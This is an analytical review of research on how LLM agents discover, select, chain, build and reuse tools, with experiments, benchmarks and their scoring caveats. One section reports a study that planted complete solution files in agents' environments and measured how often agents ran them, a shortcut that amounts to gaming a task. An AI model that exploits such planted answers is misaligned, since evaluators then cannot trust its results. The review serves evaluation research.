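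$$C = \Pr(\text{hold}), \quad R = \Pr(\text{build} \mid \text{hold}), \quad E = \Pr(\text{win} \mid \text{build}), \quad S = \Pr(\text{win}).$$

$C$ is curiosity, $R$ is recognition, $E$ is efficiency and $S$ is overall success. Every win comes either with the tool or without it, so

$$S = \Pr(\text{win} \cap \text{build}) + \Pr(\text{win} \cap \neg\text{build}).$$

An agent cannot build the tool without holding the parts. The chance that it builds is therefore the chance that it holds them times the chance that it then builds, or $CR$. Multiplying by the chance of winning after building gives $CRE$ for the first term. If $G$ stands for the second term, success without the tool, then

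$$S = CRE + G.$$

Two invented agents show why the breakdown is useful.

| | $C$ | $R$ | $E$ | $CRE$ | $G$ | $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.66 |
| Agent B | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.09 | 0.57 | 0.66 |

Agents A and B both succeed about 66% of the time, so a benchmark that reported only success rates would score them the same. But Agent A gets more than half of its successes by building the tool, while Agent B gets most of its successes by hand. Agent B rarely builds the tool, though it almost always succeeds when it does.

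$G$ is easy to misread as skill at doing the task by hand. It also depends on how often the agent skips the tool, because an agent that always builds must have a $G$ of zero however good it is by hand. Dividing $G$ by $1 - CR$, the share of episodes without the tool, gives the success rate in those episodes, which can be written $g$. It is about 0.55 for Agent A and 0.63 for Agent B. Success is then

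$$S = CR \cdot E + (1 - CR) \cdot g,$$

so building more often raises success only if $E$ is larger than $g$. If both agents built every time they held the parts, and $E$ and $g$ stayed the same, Agent A would reach 77% and Agent B 93%. Those are optimistic figures, because $E$ comes only from episodes in which the agent chose to build, and these may have been the easier ones.

Because the equation holds for any agent by definition, only measurements can show whether curiosity, recognition and efficiency are separate abilities.

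### The locked-door game

Klein-Seetharaman and colleagues measured the three quantities in a text game. An agent must open $n$ locked doors. Each time it examines a door, the door drops a key to a random door, possibly a key the agent already has, and a part of one of $T$ types. The agent can pick up everything on the ground without using an action. Combining two parts takes an action and does nothing unless they are the one correct pair, which makes a machine. When the agent uses the machine on a door, it gets that door's key.

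An agent can also ignore the parts and go on examining doors until it has every key, which the researchers call grinding. This is the classic problem of collecting a full set of coupons from random packets. It takes $nH_n$ tries on average, where $H_n = 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{n}$, and opening the doors takes $n$ more actions. The researchers set the budget 20% above that average:

$$B = \lfloor 1.2(nH_n + n) \rfloor.$$

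With ten doors, grinding takes about 39 actions on average, and the budget is 47. Opening the doors uses ten actions, which leaves the agent 37 tries, enough to find every key about 81% of the time. Building is quicker and more likely to succeed. With four types of part, it takes at most 32 actions on average, and even an agent that has to try all six possible pairs has about a 99% chance of finding the parts it needs within the budget.

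Most models were trained on text about games in which wood and sticks make tools. The researchers therefore gave the doors, keys, parts and machine new random names in every episode, so that a model could not guess the recipe from the names. Animal researchers use unfamiliar objects for much the same reason.

Ten models played 180 episodes each, 20 for every combination of nine, ten or eleven doors and two, three or four types of part. Larger models generally succeeded more often, but they did not consistently build the machine more often. Claude Opus 4.8 built it less often than Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest of three Anthropic models. In Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family, the model with 27 billion parameters (27B) built it less often than the 4B model. Curiosity and efficiency mostly rose with size, but recognition dropped.

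In a variant with a two-stage recipe, the larger Claude models were much less likely than Haiku to take the first step, but once they had taken it, they were about as likely as Haiku to take the second. The researchers suspect a selection effect, in which the runs that got through the first step were those where the model was already inclined to build.

The game measures less than the names of the three quantities imply. Parts fall out with the keys, and there is no penalty for picking them up, so an agent that seeks only keys will usually end up holding the right parts anyway. "Curiosity" here is largely a matter of examining enough doors. "Recognition" includes lucky combinations. With two types of part there is only one pair to try, so any attempt to combine different parts makes the machine. Finding a machine that the designers put there is also different from inventing one, a distinction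 that *Understanding Tool Discovery and Tool Innovation Using Active Inference* (Collis, Kinghorn and Buckley, 2023) makes for artificial agents.

The evidence for a fall in recognition is also limited, despite the 1,800 episodes. Four models built so rarely that their efficiency scores were too uncertain to plot, so the main charts leave them out. That leaves three Claude and three Qwen models to establish a trend with size. One of the omitted models was the smallest Qwen3.5 model, so within that family building was rare at 2B, more common at 4B, and less common again by 27B.

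In an earlier pilot, *Resource-Bounded Discovery of Reusable Actions* (Klein-Seetharaman, 2026), five models played eight episodes each. Gemini 2.5 Pro built the machine most often, in 88% of episodes, but won only 38%, while Opus 4.8 built it in 38% and won half. All the models used the machine whenever they had built it, but 22% to 43% of their actions made no progress. Klein-Seetharaman concluded that the main weakness was inefficient use, whereas the larger experiment found that it was recognition. The pilot was too small to settle the question, because three wins in eight episodes is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 14% to 69%.

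### Tools without labels

Klein-Seetharaman and colleagues studied recognition alone in a second test, where the agent doesn't have to gather or build anything. It gets a long-division problem and between 4 and 20 tools with names like "tool_k". Every tool has the same description, which says only that calling it may or may not help. One tool returns the answer and the rest return "no result". The agent can try the tools or do the division itself.

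Qwen3.5 gave the clearest result. Its recognition score fell from 0.29 in the 2B model to 0.10 in the 4B, 0.05 in the 9B and 0.02 in the 27B, while overall success rose from 0.46 in the smallest model to 0.88 in the largest. The 2B model solved 35 of 180 problems by hand and made 3.1 tool calls per problem. The 27B model solved 157 by hand and made 0.2 calls per problem, and it never tried a tool in 154 of its 180 runs.

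The scoring method helps explain these recognition figures. The researchers ran each problem once, with every tool returning "no result". They then scored the run once per tool, as though that tool had been the working one, and gave credit if the agent had called it before answering. Recognition is therefore roughly the share of the available tools that an agent tried. The 27B model averaged 0.2 calls per run, or about 36 calls over 180 runs, and dividing that by the 1,560 scored cases gives 0.02. An agent could not tell from a tool's appearance or behavior that it was the right one before calling it.

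Recognition changed less regularly with model size in two older Qwen families. In Qwen2.5, it peaked at 0.72 in the 3B model and then fell to 0.15 in the 32B model. In Qwen3, it peaked at 0.93 in the 8B model and then fell to 0.06 in the 32B model.

The researchers then made one change to the prompt, stating that exactly one of the tools could solve the problem, without revealing which. Recognition in the 27B Qwen3.5 model rose from 0.02 to 0.60, and its tool calls rose from 0.2 to 5.6 per run. Recognition in the 32B models of Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 rose to 0.89 and 0.85. Across the Qwen3.5 family, scores now fell and then rose with model size (0.42, 0.28, 0.24 and 0.60). The researchers attribute this pattern to small models needing the tools, middle-sized ones overrating their own arithmetic, and the largest trying the tools as a hedge. They acknowledge that they inferred this from counts of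 tool calls and sample transcripts, and that they did not manipulate confidence directly.

### Ability or propensity?

The 27B model's recognition score of 0.02 shows that it seldom tried the tools, but not that it was unable to find the one that worked. It might reasonably have ignored them, since they were unlabeled and might not have helped. Its instructions told it to act efficiently under a strict budget, and it got 87% of the problems right without tools.

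Klein-Seetharaman and colleagues partly agree, saying that a capable model had no reason to spend its budget on probing. They also call grinding shortsighted, though, because harder problems will eventually defeat an agent that never looks for a reusable method. Their criticism has some support, since the budget grew by 1,800 tokens for each extra tool, which left room to try several. But leaving the tools alone is not yet a mistake if the model solves the problems it faces.

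By contrast, the 32B Qwen3 model solved none of its 180 problems by hand, yet it still tried only about 6% of the tools. It was evidently able to search, because it tried most of the tools once the prompt said that one worked, but it didn't search when it needed to. The same low score can thus reflect a sensible choice in one model and a damaging lapse in another, and evaluators need the success rate by hand to distinguish them.

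The changed prompt does not isolate ability either. Once an agent knows that one tool works, it can go through the list without first discovering that tools are worth trying. So the original prompt measures mostly propensity, and the changed prompt measures persistence in a search. Neither tests whether an agent can work out from evidence what an unfamiliar tool is good for. *OpaqueToolsBench* (2026) comes closer, because its agents have to learn how poorly documented tools behave by using them.

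When tools come with clear labels, models tend to make the opposite mistake and call them too often. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave six models tasks that ranged from trivial to impossible without a tool. Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 tool calls on 750 easy tasks. When asked to use tools sparingly, models made fewer necessary calls as well as fewer unnecessary ones. For one 4B Qwen model, each avoided call reduced accuracy about two and a half times as much on hard tasks as on easy ones.

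Sun and colleagues also looked for signs that the models had the information to choose better. They recorded which tasks each model failed without tools, then trained a simple classifier to predict those failures from the model's internal activity just before it began to answer. Given one task that needed a tool and one that didn't, the classifier ranked them correctly 89% to 96% of the time. When they used the classifier's predictions to start the model's answers with a sentence such as "I need to use a tool for this question", tool calls fell by 38% and accuracy by only 1.7%.

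This suggests that overuse is at least partly a matter of propensity, though "already know" in the title is somewhat too strong. The classifier may be detecting that a problem contains huge numbers, which is useful but isn't the same as the model knowing its own limits. It still predicted well among tasks of the same difficulty level, so it is less likely to be detecting only obvious signs of difficulty.

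A third experiment measures separately whether agents find something useful and whether they act on it. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) planted complete solutions in the environments where agents worked, for example as a file called solution.sh. On a benchmark of command-line tasks, agents saw the file in 79% to 81% of runs but opened or ran it in 37% to 50%. On a benchmark of everyday errands, the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b saw a command documented as returning the complete solution in 97.5% of runs and called it in 0.5%.

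Engländer and colleagues had another model read the agents' written reasoning after each ignored solution, and it found no case of suspicion. Usually the agent never mentioned the solution, or mentioned it and moved on. Agents may still have taken the file for a trap, or avoided it as cheating, without writing that down. But renaming the file README.md made no difference either, which counts against a simple aversion to the word "solution".

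Small changes had large effects here too. On the command-line tasks, a generic message asking gpt-oss-120b to reflect on what it had just seen raised its use of the file from 37% to 53%. An explicit instruction to find and run the file raised it to 95%. These agents could use the solution but mostly didn't unless prompted. This offers little reassurance to a tester concerned with misuse, since a user can supply the missing prompt.

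Reasoning effort also affected how often gpt-oss-120b used the solution after seeing it, from 18% of the time at low effort to 46% at high effort. Klein-Seetharaman and colleagues switched off the reasoning mode in Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 for the long-division experiment. With reasoning on, those models might have tried more tools, or they might have become better at division and tried even fewer. The experiment's trend with model size therefore applies only to models answering without extended reasoning.

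### When a working tool stops working

Tool selection also includes giving up a tool that has stopped working. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, a person works out a rule for sorting cards, and the tester then changes the rule without warning. *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) adapts this test for agents running in a harness.

The agent spends 90 turns arranging meetings. It has three groups of interchangeable tools for finding a free slot, but only one group works at a time, and the others return only a failure message. The working group changes after turn 15 and may change again after turns 40 and 65. At each of the later points, Ye saved the session and continued it in three ways: switching to a group that had worked before, switching to one that had not, or keeping the same group. The continuation with the same group is the control, which shows how the agent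 would have behaved at that stage without a change.

An AI agent can start every condition with an identical history, which animal researchers cannot arrange for their subjects. A crow that has completed one condition brings the practice to the next, and this was a problem in Wimpenny and colleagues' final trials.

Ye's main score is the share of calls that go to the working group after a change, multiplied across all the changes so far. GPT-5.5 scored poorly on this measure. After turn 40, however, it sent 52% of its calls to the working group both when an earlier group came back into use and when nothing had changed, so much of its low score reflects a habit of calling several groups at once. This habit wasted calls, but GPT-5.5 still completed 87% of turns when the working group changed to an unfamiliar one. DeepSeek-V4-Pro tended to settle on one group early and stay with it. It scored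 higher than GPT-5.5 for shifting in the same condition, 0.38 against 0.14, but completed only 66% of turns.

Ye then added an instruction to reuse whichever tool had just succeeded and to switch groups after a failure. GPT-5.5's average score rose from 0.14 to 0.86 and DeepSeek's from 0.38 to 0.74, so the stronger models could shift when the prompt told them how. The scores of two weaker models, MiMo-V2.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, barely changed. One failed instruction is not enough to show whether they lack the ability or need a different prompt.

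The main experiment used 16 runs per model, and the test of the added instruction used eight. Ye did check several other explanations. Swapping which tools played which role did not change GPT-5.5's pattern, and in a handful of runs a clearer error message did not help GPT-5.5 or DeepSeek adapt. A search of the written reasoning found no explicit mention of a test in 35,095 passages from DeepSeek, and 37 mentions in 44,240 from MiMo. These agents gave little sign of treating the task as a test, though a model might suspect one without writing it down.

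### What does not carry over

Unlike a crow, a language model may have read the original trap-tube experiment, the criticisms and the answers. In *A little less conversation, a little more action, please*, Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues (2024) warn that any benchmark with fixed questions carries this risk, since developers may train later models on those questions. They tested three language models in Animal-AI, a simulated 3D laboratory with tasks adapted from animal research, including some that involve tools. Children aged six to ten outperformed all three models, which are now more than two years old. The tasks were initially kept secret for use in a competition but have since become public, according to *The Animal-AI Environment* (2023).

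Random names solve only part of this problem, because they stop a model from remembering which parts make the machine but not from learning that parts in this kind of game usually combine into something. Klein-Seetharaman and colleagues have published their code and full transcripts, so others can check the work, but future models can also train on it. If a later model builds the machine right away, it may have become better at discovering tools, or it may have learned this game.

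The choice of names can also affect the results. Before the main experiment, the researchers gave Claude Opus the same 40 games under three naming schemes. It won 24 with invented words such as "mifkand", but it sometimes made up a fantasy plot and acted on rules that did not exist. With random strings such as "5GOSZE6r", it lost track of what it was holding and won none. It won 26 with single letters. Someone who had tried only the random strings would have concluded that Opus could not play the game, much as early researchers concluded that dogs could not track hidden objects.

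Wording other than names also affects how models behave. Another of Ye's tasks had five groups of tools. GPT-5.5 called all five groups per turn when the descriptions presented them as parts of one service, but about one when they presented them as rival providers. *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (2025), which gave language models psychological tests of memory and self-control, also found that results shifted when the prompt changed. It recommends looking for agreement among several experiments, because any one result may be an artifact of its task or materials. An animal's performance also depends on the apparatus, as the apes with sticks showed, but researchers can reword a prompt in endless ways, and no version is obviously neutral.

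Translating an animal task into text can also remove the need for the ability it was meant to test. *CheeseBench* (Bugaud, 2026) turned nine laboratory tests for rodents into text grids. In the original water maze, a rat must remember the location of a platform hidden below the surface. In the text version, a symbol marks the platform, and a simple route-finding program that reads the grid succeeds every time. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 86.7% over the nine tests, compared with roughly 78.9% for rodents, but the comparison means little where the model and the rodents face different problems. The rodent figures are also estimates from published learning curves for animals that had several sessions of training.

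It is also unclear whether the subject of these experiments is the model alone or the model together with its harness. A crow has its own memory and beak, but a model gets its memory and means of acting from the harness. In Bugaud's tests, one model's success ranged from 20% to 57% depending on settings such as how much history it saw and how many moves it made at a time. Each setting had few trials, so the exact range is uncertain, but Bugaud concludes that the benchmark measures the "agent-plus-interface system". Engländer and colleagues saw a larger gap on ordinary programming problems with no planted solutions. With a command line but no file editor, gpt-oss-120b solved 45.9% of them in one harness and 5.8% in another.

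Repeating a test doesn't solve this, because 180 games played by one model in one harness are more like 180 trials with a single crow than a sample of 180 crows. They can give a precise estimate for that model in that harness without showing whether the pattern comes from the model. Ye addressed this by repeating the experiment in a second harness, with four runs for each of three models. DeepSeek again stuck with its first choice and GPT-5.5 again spread its calls across groups, so at least those habits seem to come from the models.

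## What do existing tool-use benchmarks measure?

Tests modeled on animal research are still rare and mostly small, so most evidence about agents' tool use comes from benchmarks, larger sets of tasks with automatic scoring. Their designers usually want to rank models or find faults to fix, so few try to separate tool skill from the other abilities a task requires. Anyone interpreting a score has to know what the designers gave the model, what they counted as success, and what else the model needed to succeed.

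### Deciding whether to call a tool

*ToolFailBench* (2026) mixes questions that need a tool with control questions that don't. Its main score is the share of tool-requiring questions on which the model calls the tool and uses the result properly. Grok-4.3 came first of 19 models with 86.3%. Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model from 2024, came third with 82.7%, so a model evidently doesn't need to be at the frontier to score well.

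A model could raise its main score by calling a tool every time, so the benchmark also reports how often each model calls one needlessly on the control questions. It separately counts how often a model skips a tool it needs and how often it calls the tool but ignores the result. Models with similar main scores have different mixes of these faults. A model that ignores a search result was right to search but then failed at reading or reasoning, which is closer to base task skill.

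*Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons* (2026) suggests a way to tell these failures apart. The tester gives the model the tool's output directly and repeats the test under several wordings of the prompt. If the model's results are stable when the output is supplied but unstable when it has to call the tool itself, the problem is in obtaining the information. The paper also advises reporting how often each model calls tools under each wording. Even a constant rate can mislead, because the model may call tools on different questions under each wording.

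### Choosing among many tools

*When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (Li, 2026) tested how well a model chooses among a growing number of "skills". Each skill had a name and a short description, such as "Calculate Sum: Calculate the sum of the given numbers". The model saw a list of 5 to 200 skills and a request that one of them fitted, and replied with only the identifier of the skill it chose. It never ran the skill, so the test mostly measures choosing, though it also depends somewhat on the ability to read a long list. The test can't show whether a model knows when to use no tool, because one skill always fits.

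GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini both chose correctly more than 90% of the time from lists of up to about 20 skills, but only about 20% of the time from 200. Li fitted the results with the curve

$$\text{accuracy} \approx \frac{\alpha}{1 + (N/\kappa)^{\gamma}},$$

where $N$ is the number of skills, $\alpha$ is the accuracy with a short list, $\kappa$ is the number of skills at which accuracy has halved, and $\gamma$ sets how steeply it falls. The halfway point was about 92 skills for GPT-4o-mini and 84 for GPT-4o. Li calls the pattern a phase transition, meaning that accuracy holds up to a critical size and then drops sharply. The fitted curve looks more gradual than that. For GPT-4o-mini it gives roughly 90% with 20 skills, 70% with 50, 45% with 100 and 20% with 200.

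Similarity between skills seems to matter more than their number. When all 20 skills in a list were distinct, both models always chose the right one. Li added competitors with similar descriptions but different functions, such as a skill for averages beside the one for sums. One competitor per skill cut accuracy by 7% to 30%, and two cut it by 17% to 63%. With the total held at 20, replacing distinct skills with pairs of similar ones cut accuracy by 18% to 30%.

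Similarity could also explain much of the decline with longer lists. Li wrote the 200 skills as five versions of each of 40 kinds, so the longest list contained four skills similar to each correct one. A model that always found the right kind of skill and then picked one of its five versions at random would score 20%, about what both models scored. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may cope with much longer lists.

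Anand and Chattaraj (2026), in *Diagnosing Tool-Selection Reasoning in LLM Agents with Canary Tools*, tested newer models, up to Claude Opus 4.8, and looked at which mistakes they made. They gave agents 12 working tools for such things as weather, arithmetic and file searches, and planted altered copies among them. There were six kinds of these "canaries":

- a copy whose description reveals that it returns old data;
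- a copy that requires something the agent can't supply, such as an access key;
- a copy with an inflated description, such as "research-grade";
- a copy that needs a login its description doesn't mention;
- a copy marked with an outdated version or date;
- a copy that is too specific, such as a weather tool for a single city.

Eight models attempted each of 120 tasks three times in every condition. On an average task, Claude Opus 4.8 made 1% of its tool calls to canaries (planted lookalike copies of tools), GPT-5.2 made 18%, GPT-4.1 made 31% and Llama 3.1 8B made 38%. The six larger commercial models rarely called most kinds of canary, but they called those with inflated descriptions in 22% of the tasks that included them. Planting all six kinds at once did not raise these models' error rates, and usually lowered them.

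Some of these mistakes are debatable. When asked to convert five miles to kilometers, GPT-4.1 called "advanced_convert_units" instead of the plain converter. Anand and Chattaraj count this as an error because the task did not need the extra power, but a user who got the right distance would have lost nothing. An agent also can't know about an undisclosed login requirement until it tries the tool. The researchers partly allow for this by recording how often an agent went on to call a correct tool. Llama did so in 18% of the tasks where it had called a canary, and Opus 4.8 did so in 82%, though Opus had only 11 such tasks.

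A model that avoids canaries more often does not always complete more tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 called them more often than Opus 4.8 but completed 84% of tasks, against 77% for Opus. Across 2,880 of the runs, calling canaries had a moderate negative correlation with completing the task (−0.34).

An agent can also choose the right tool and then call it wrongly. *KaliBench* (2026) tests whether models can write commands for the security programs in Kali Linux, an operating system made for testing networks, and scores the choice of program separately from its arguments. On average, 24 configurations of open-weight models named the web scanner nikto correctly 98.6% of the time, but they never got the whole command exactly right. The benchmark scores commands without running them, so it may reject some that would have worked. Even so, a test of selection alone would have given these models near-perfect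 scores on nikto despite their difficulty writing commands for it.

Many harnesses search a large tool library and show the model only a shortlist, so an agent sometimes picks a wrong tool because the shortlist left out the right one. According to *ToolBottleneckBench* (2026), an earlier test, Tool-MenuBench, records whether the correct next tool was on the shortlist separately from whether the model then chose a wrong one. Without separate records, a tester may blame the model when the harness's search failed.

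### Scoring steps or outcomes

When a task requires several tools in sequence, a benchmark designer can score what the agent did or what it achieved. *SO-Arena* (2026) describes how two widely used benchmarks do this. In the multi-turn part of the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, the agent works in a simulated system, and a checker compares the system's state and the results of the agent's calls with those of a reference solution. ToolSandbox lists events that must happen in order, called milestones, and events that must not happen, called minefields. The score depends on how closely the run matches the milestones, and it drops to zero if a minefield event occurs.

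Scoring steps can penalize a good agent for solving a task differently than expected. Anand and Chattaraj rejected a rule that checked whether the agent had called every expected tool, because capable models sometimes worked out a step by reasoning instead of calling the tool. Scoring outcomes avoids this problem but doesn't show whether a correct answer came from a well-planned chain of tools, base task skill or a lucky guess.

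Some researchers use both kinds of score. *Explore Separately, Adopt Selectively* (2026) reports that PlanBench-XL gives credit only if the answer is correct and the agent has covered the solution path. This excludes lucky guesses, but a failing score doesn't show which requirement the agent missed. *Choosing Before Acting* (2026) reports the task completion rate and Tool F1 separately. Tool F1 compares the tools an agent selected with those in a reference solution, and penalizes the agent both for leaving out tools that the reference used and for adding ones that it didn't.

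### Planning a chain in advance

*AgentOrch* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on chaining. It uses 650 office procedures from Workato, a company that makes software for automating such work and employs several of the researchers. A procedure might involve looking up a customer in Salesforce, choosing the next step based on what the record contains and posting a message in Slack. Each procedure has a fixed description and several variants, 3,220 in all, with different inputs and conditions, such as an empty list or a tool that fails. Every model has the same 64 tools. The description presents the requirements out of sequence, so the model has to work out the order of the steps, but it states any ordering rule that the procedure imposes.

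The researchers compared two ways of working. In global orchestration, the model writes a complete workflow, with its branches and loops, before seeing any input. The workflow then runs on every variant without calling the model again. Step-by-step interaction is the ordinary agent loop, in which the model sees the input and chooses each call after reading the last result. Writing all the workflows took 650 calls to Claude Opus 5 with reasoning, while doing the same work step by step took 11,964.

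The main score is orchestration accuracy. For a single run, it is

$$\text{orchestration accuracy} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{s + o + e + r + c}{5} + d\right),$$

where every letter is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The five in the fraction cover the steps:

- $s$: the agent used the same tools as the reference workflow, the same number of times;
- $o$: it used them in the same order;
- $e$: it passed $s$ and $o$, and no call failed unexpectedly;
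- $r$: the required arguments were right;
- $c$: the run followed the right branches and ended properly.

The last letter, $d$, is 1 if the run made all the required changes, such as updating a record, and no unwanted ones. Final accuracy doesn't depend on the steps. A run passes if $d$ is 1 and any output the procedure should return is correct.

An agent that does everything right but looks up one record twice fails $s$ and $o$, and therefore $e$. If it passes the rest, its orchestration accuracy is 0.7 and its final accuracy is 1. An agent that follows every step but returns the wrong total scores 1 for orchestration and 0 for final accuracy. Liu and colleagues argue that steps should be scored because a company may require approval before a payment, and an agent that pays first has broken that rule even if the books end up the same. That is a good reason to score the order of steps, but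 the same scoring method also deducts points for a harmless extra lookup.

Step-by-step interaction was more accurate for every model. The gap in orchestration accuracy fell by about 79% between GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude Opus 5 with reasoning, but the gap in final accuracy hardly changed.

| Model | Measure | Written in advance | Step by step | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Orchestration accuracy | 10.11% | 50.78% | 40.67 |
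| Claude Opus 5 with reasoning | Orchestration accuracy | 59.88% | 68.41% | 8.53 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Final accuracy | 4.32% | 30.06% | 25.74 |
| Claude Opus 5 with reasoning | Final accuracy | 32.33% | 55.31% | 22.98 |

The difference between the two measures comes largely from the output. Opus 5's advance workflows returned the right output in 48% of runs, compared with about 78% when it worked step by step, a figure implied by the published averages. Advance workflows still made relative progress on final accuracy, rising from about a seventh of the step-by-step score to more than half. But the 8.53-point gap understates how far planning ahead still trails step-by-step work in producing the right output.

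Much of the early gap also came from workflows that did not run. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, 75% of the runs with advance workflows produced nothing that could be scored, mostly because the workflows were invalid, and each of those runs counted as zero. For Opus 5 with reasoning, the figure was 6%. Without these runs, GPT-3.5 Turbo's advance workflows would average about 41% for orchestration accuracy and Opus 5's about 64%, which would make the gaps roughly 10 and 5 points. These averages probably overstate the models' accuracy, because a weak model is more likely to write a valid workflow for an easy procedure. Still, they suggest that the models improved more at writing workflows that run than at planning the steps inside them.

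Larger models did not reliably do better. In the Qwen2.5 family, the gap in orchestration accuracy was 36.3 points at 0.5 billion parameters, 27.9 at 7 billion and 36.7 at 72 billion. In Gemma 3, it widened from 26.6 points at 4 billion to 32.5 at 27 billion. Turning on reasoning raised the accuracy of advance workflows for four of eight models and lowered it for the other four. The effects ranged from +13.4 points for Opus 5 to −9.9 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

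The smallest models also had surprisingly high step-by-step scores. Qwen2.5 scored 36.5% with 0.5 billion parameters and 30.5% with 7 billion. An agent can avoid unwanted changes by doing very little, and some variants may require little action, so part of this score may not reflect orchestration.

### Why advance workflows fail

Liu and colleagues tested several changes to find out what limited the workflows that models wrote in advance. Showing the model the actual input before it wrote the workflow made almost no difference, an average of −0.18 points across six models. Having the model build the workflow piece by piece, with a program checking each addition, raised accuracy by an average of 10 points across another set of six models, although the effect ranged from +24.5 points for Llama 3.3 70B to −6.9 for Qwen3-4B.

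They also ran the finished workflows, showed each model what had happened and asked it to revise its work. After three rounds, all eight models had improved, by 6.2 points on average. The gain was nearly the same on variants the models had received no feedback on, so the revisions had not just fitted the workflows to the cases that feedback covered.

Revision turned 641 invalid workflows into valid ones, mostly by fixing how they called their tools. Of these, 538 had been readable as workflows but had an argument of the wrong type, a missing field or a faulty reference to the result of an earlier step. In the three models analyzed most closely, repairing invalid workflows accounted for 93% of the total gain. Showing those models the error messages from a check made before running anything was enough alone to recover about three-quarters of that gain.

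A faulty reference between steps is a failure of chaining, which depends on passing results from one call to the next, while an argument of the wrong type is closer to a programming slip. The benchmark's overall score reflects both, along with the ability to read a business procedure and write in an unfamiliar workflow format. Step-by-step agents avoid many of these errors because they can look at a result before writing the next call, which may be why length affected the two methods so differently. Across 31 models, orchestration accuracy for workflows written in advance fell from 18.8% on procedures with one or two calls to 8.3% on those with six or more, while step-by-step accuracy stayed between 45% and 47%. Involving more applications lowered both methods' scores but barely changed the gap between them.

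### A long task scored by its result

*The Tool Decathlon* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) scores only the result, using a script written for each task to check whether the final state is correct. The benchmark has 108 tasks across 32 applications with 604 tools, and a typical task takes about 20 turns. In one task, the agent has to find homework submissions in an email inbox, download the Python files, run each one to look for errors and enter grades in Canvas, a course management system. The agent has to grade only the latest version if a student has submitted twice.

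Requests in the Tool Decathlon are often vague, as users' requests tend to be. One asks the agent to update candidates' information in a database without specifying the format, which the agent has to infer from existing entries. The agent therefore has to work out both what the user wants and how to do it, and it is free to choose its own route. AgentOrch's descriptions, by contrast, spell out what the procedure requires.

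The best model in the original tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5, completed 38.6% of the tasks, and the best open-weight model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, completed 20.1%. Those results date from October 2025, so they are not a reliable guide to current models. They also can't be compared directly with AgentOrch's final accuracy, because the tasks, tools and instructions differ.

The Tool Decathlon is the more realistic test of whether an agent can get work done, but it gives less information about tool skill. For example, an agent that gives one student the wrong grade fails the task, whether it missed an email, misread an error message or forgot the rule about repeat submissions. Choosing the right tool is also easier than choosing from all 604 tools, because the agent gets only the applications each task needs (fewer than ten), with all of their tools.

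### Building and reusing tools

An agent may be able to write a tool when asked but never think of doing so itself. It may also build a good tool and then fail to reuse it. CREATOR, a 2023 system, already treated making a tool and using it as separate steps, and the 2024 benchmark UltraTool covered planning, creation and use. CREATOR's tools were mostly disposable, as *Evolving from Tool User to Creator via Training-Free Experience Reuse* (2026) points out, and so are those of the more recent Live-SWE-agent. Other systems keep a library of their tools, and the system in that paper also merges similar tools and discards weak ones.

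*Tool-Genesis* (Xia, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can design a set of tools and write working code for them from a loose description of what users need. There are 86 such sets, with 508 tools in the reference versions. The researchers check whether the tools run, whether their interfaces match the reference, and whether they pass tests that the model has not seen. Finally, they give the tools to a separate agent, a Qwen3 model with 14 billion parameters, and see whether it can complete tasks with them. Because this agent is the same for every model tested, a model gets no credit for being good at using the tools it builds.

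In a single attempt, GPT-5.1 produced tools that ran 76% of the time, but only 16% passed the strict tests, which include invalid and extreme inputs. The agent using these tools succeeded on 37% of its tasks. When GPT-5.1 could run and correct its code over up to ten steps, 94% of the tools ran, 25% passed the strict tests, and the agent's success rate rose to 60%. Gemini 3 Flash improved even more, with the share of its tools that ran rising from 14% to 98% and the agent's success rate from 10% to 58%. A low score on a single attempt may therefore reflect the lack of a chance to debug more than the model's ability to build tools.

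The results also show that outcome scores can miss faults in an agent's tools. Only a quarter of GPT-5.1's corrected tools passed the strict tests, but the agent completed more than half of its tasks with them, presumably because those tasks rarely involved the inputs that broke the tools.

*Beyond Task Completion* (Kaliyev and Maryanskyy, 2026) examines what happens to tools after an agent makes them. Its benchmark, EvolveTool-Bench, puts 11 tasks in a fixed sequence. The first three can be done with supplied tools. The next two need an ability those tools lack, which gives the agent a reason to build a new one. Two more could reuse that new ability, and one needs several abilities together. The remaining three return to an earlier requirement or include awkward inputs.

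The researchers ran Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, under five sets of rules. When it was forbidden to change its tools, it completed 33.7% of the checked tasks. When it could add tools without testing them, it made 114 and completed 35.8%. When, in a version inspired by CREATOR, it had to decide explicitly before starting each task whether to build a tool, it made 111 and completed 28.7%. None of these differences was statistically reliable, but the agent got little or no benefit from more than a hundred new tools.

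To find out why, the researchers repeated the runs, kept the code and tested 222 tools on new inputs for the same job. Of these, 215 got every input wrong. The agents had apparently written code that worked for little beyond the example they were given. Tools that Kaliyev and Maryanskyy wrote by hand passed every test, as did one of the model's tools, which suggests that the tests were not too hard. The researchers have not entirely ruled out that some tools returned the right content in a format the tests don't accept. In a separate trial with a Claude Sonnet model, the agent completed 95% of a session's tasks while relying on a decoder that failed on every new input.

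The benchmark also records whether a task succeeds when the agent reuses a tool. About a third of these tasks succeeded, whether the agent had built its own tools or had only the supplied ones. Counting reuse alone would therefore be misleading, since an agent may keep reusing a broken tool. The success rate is also an imperfect measure of tool quality, because a task can fail for reasons unrelated to the tool.

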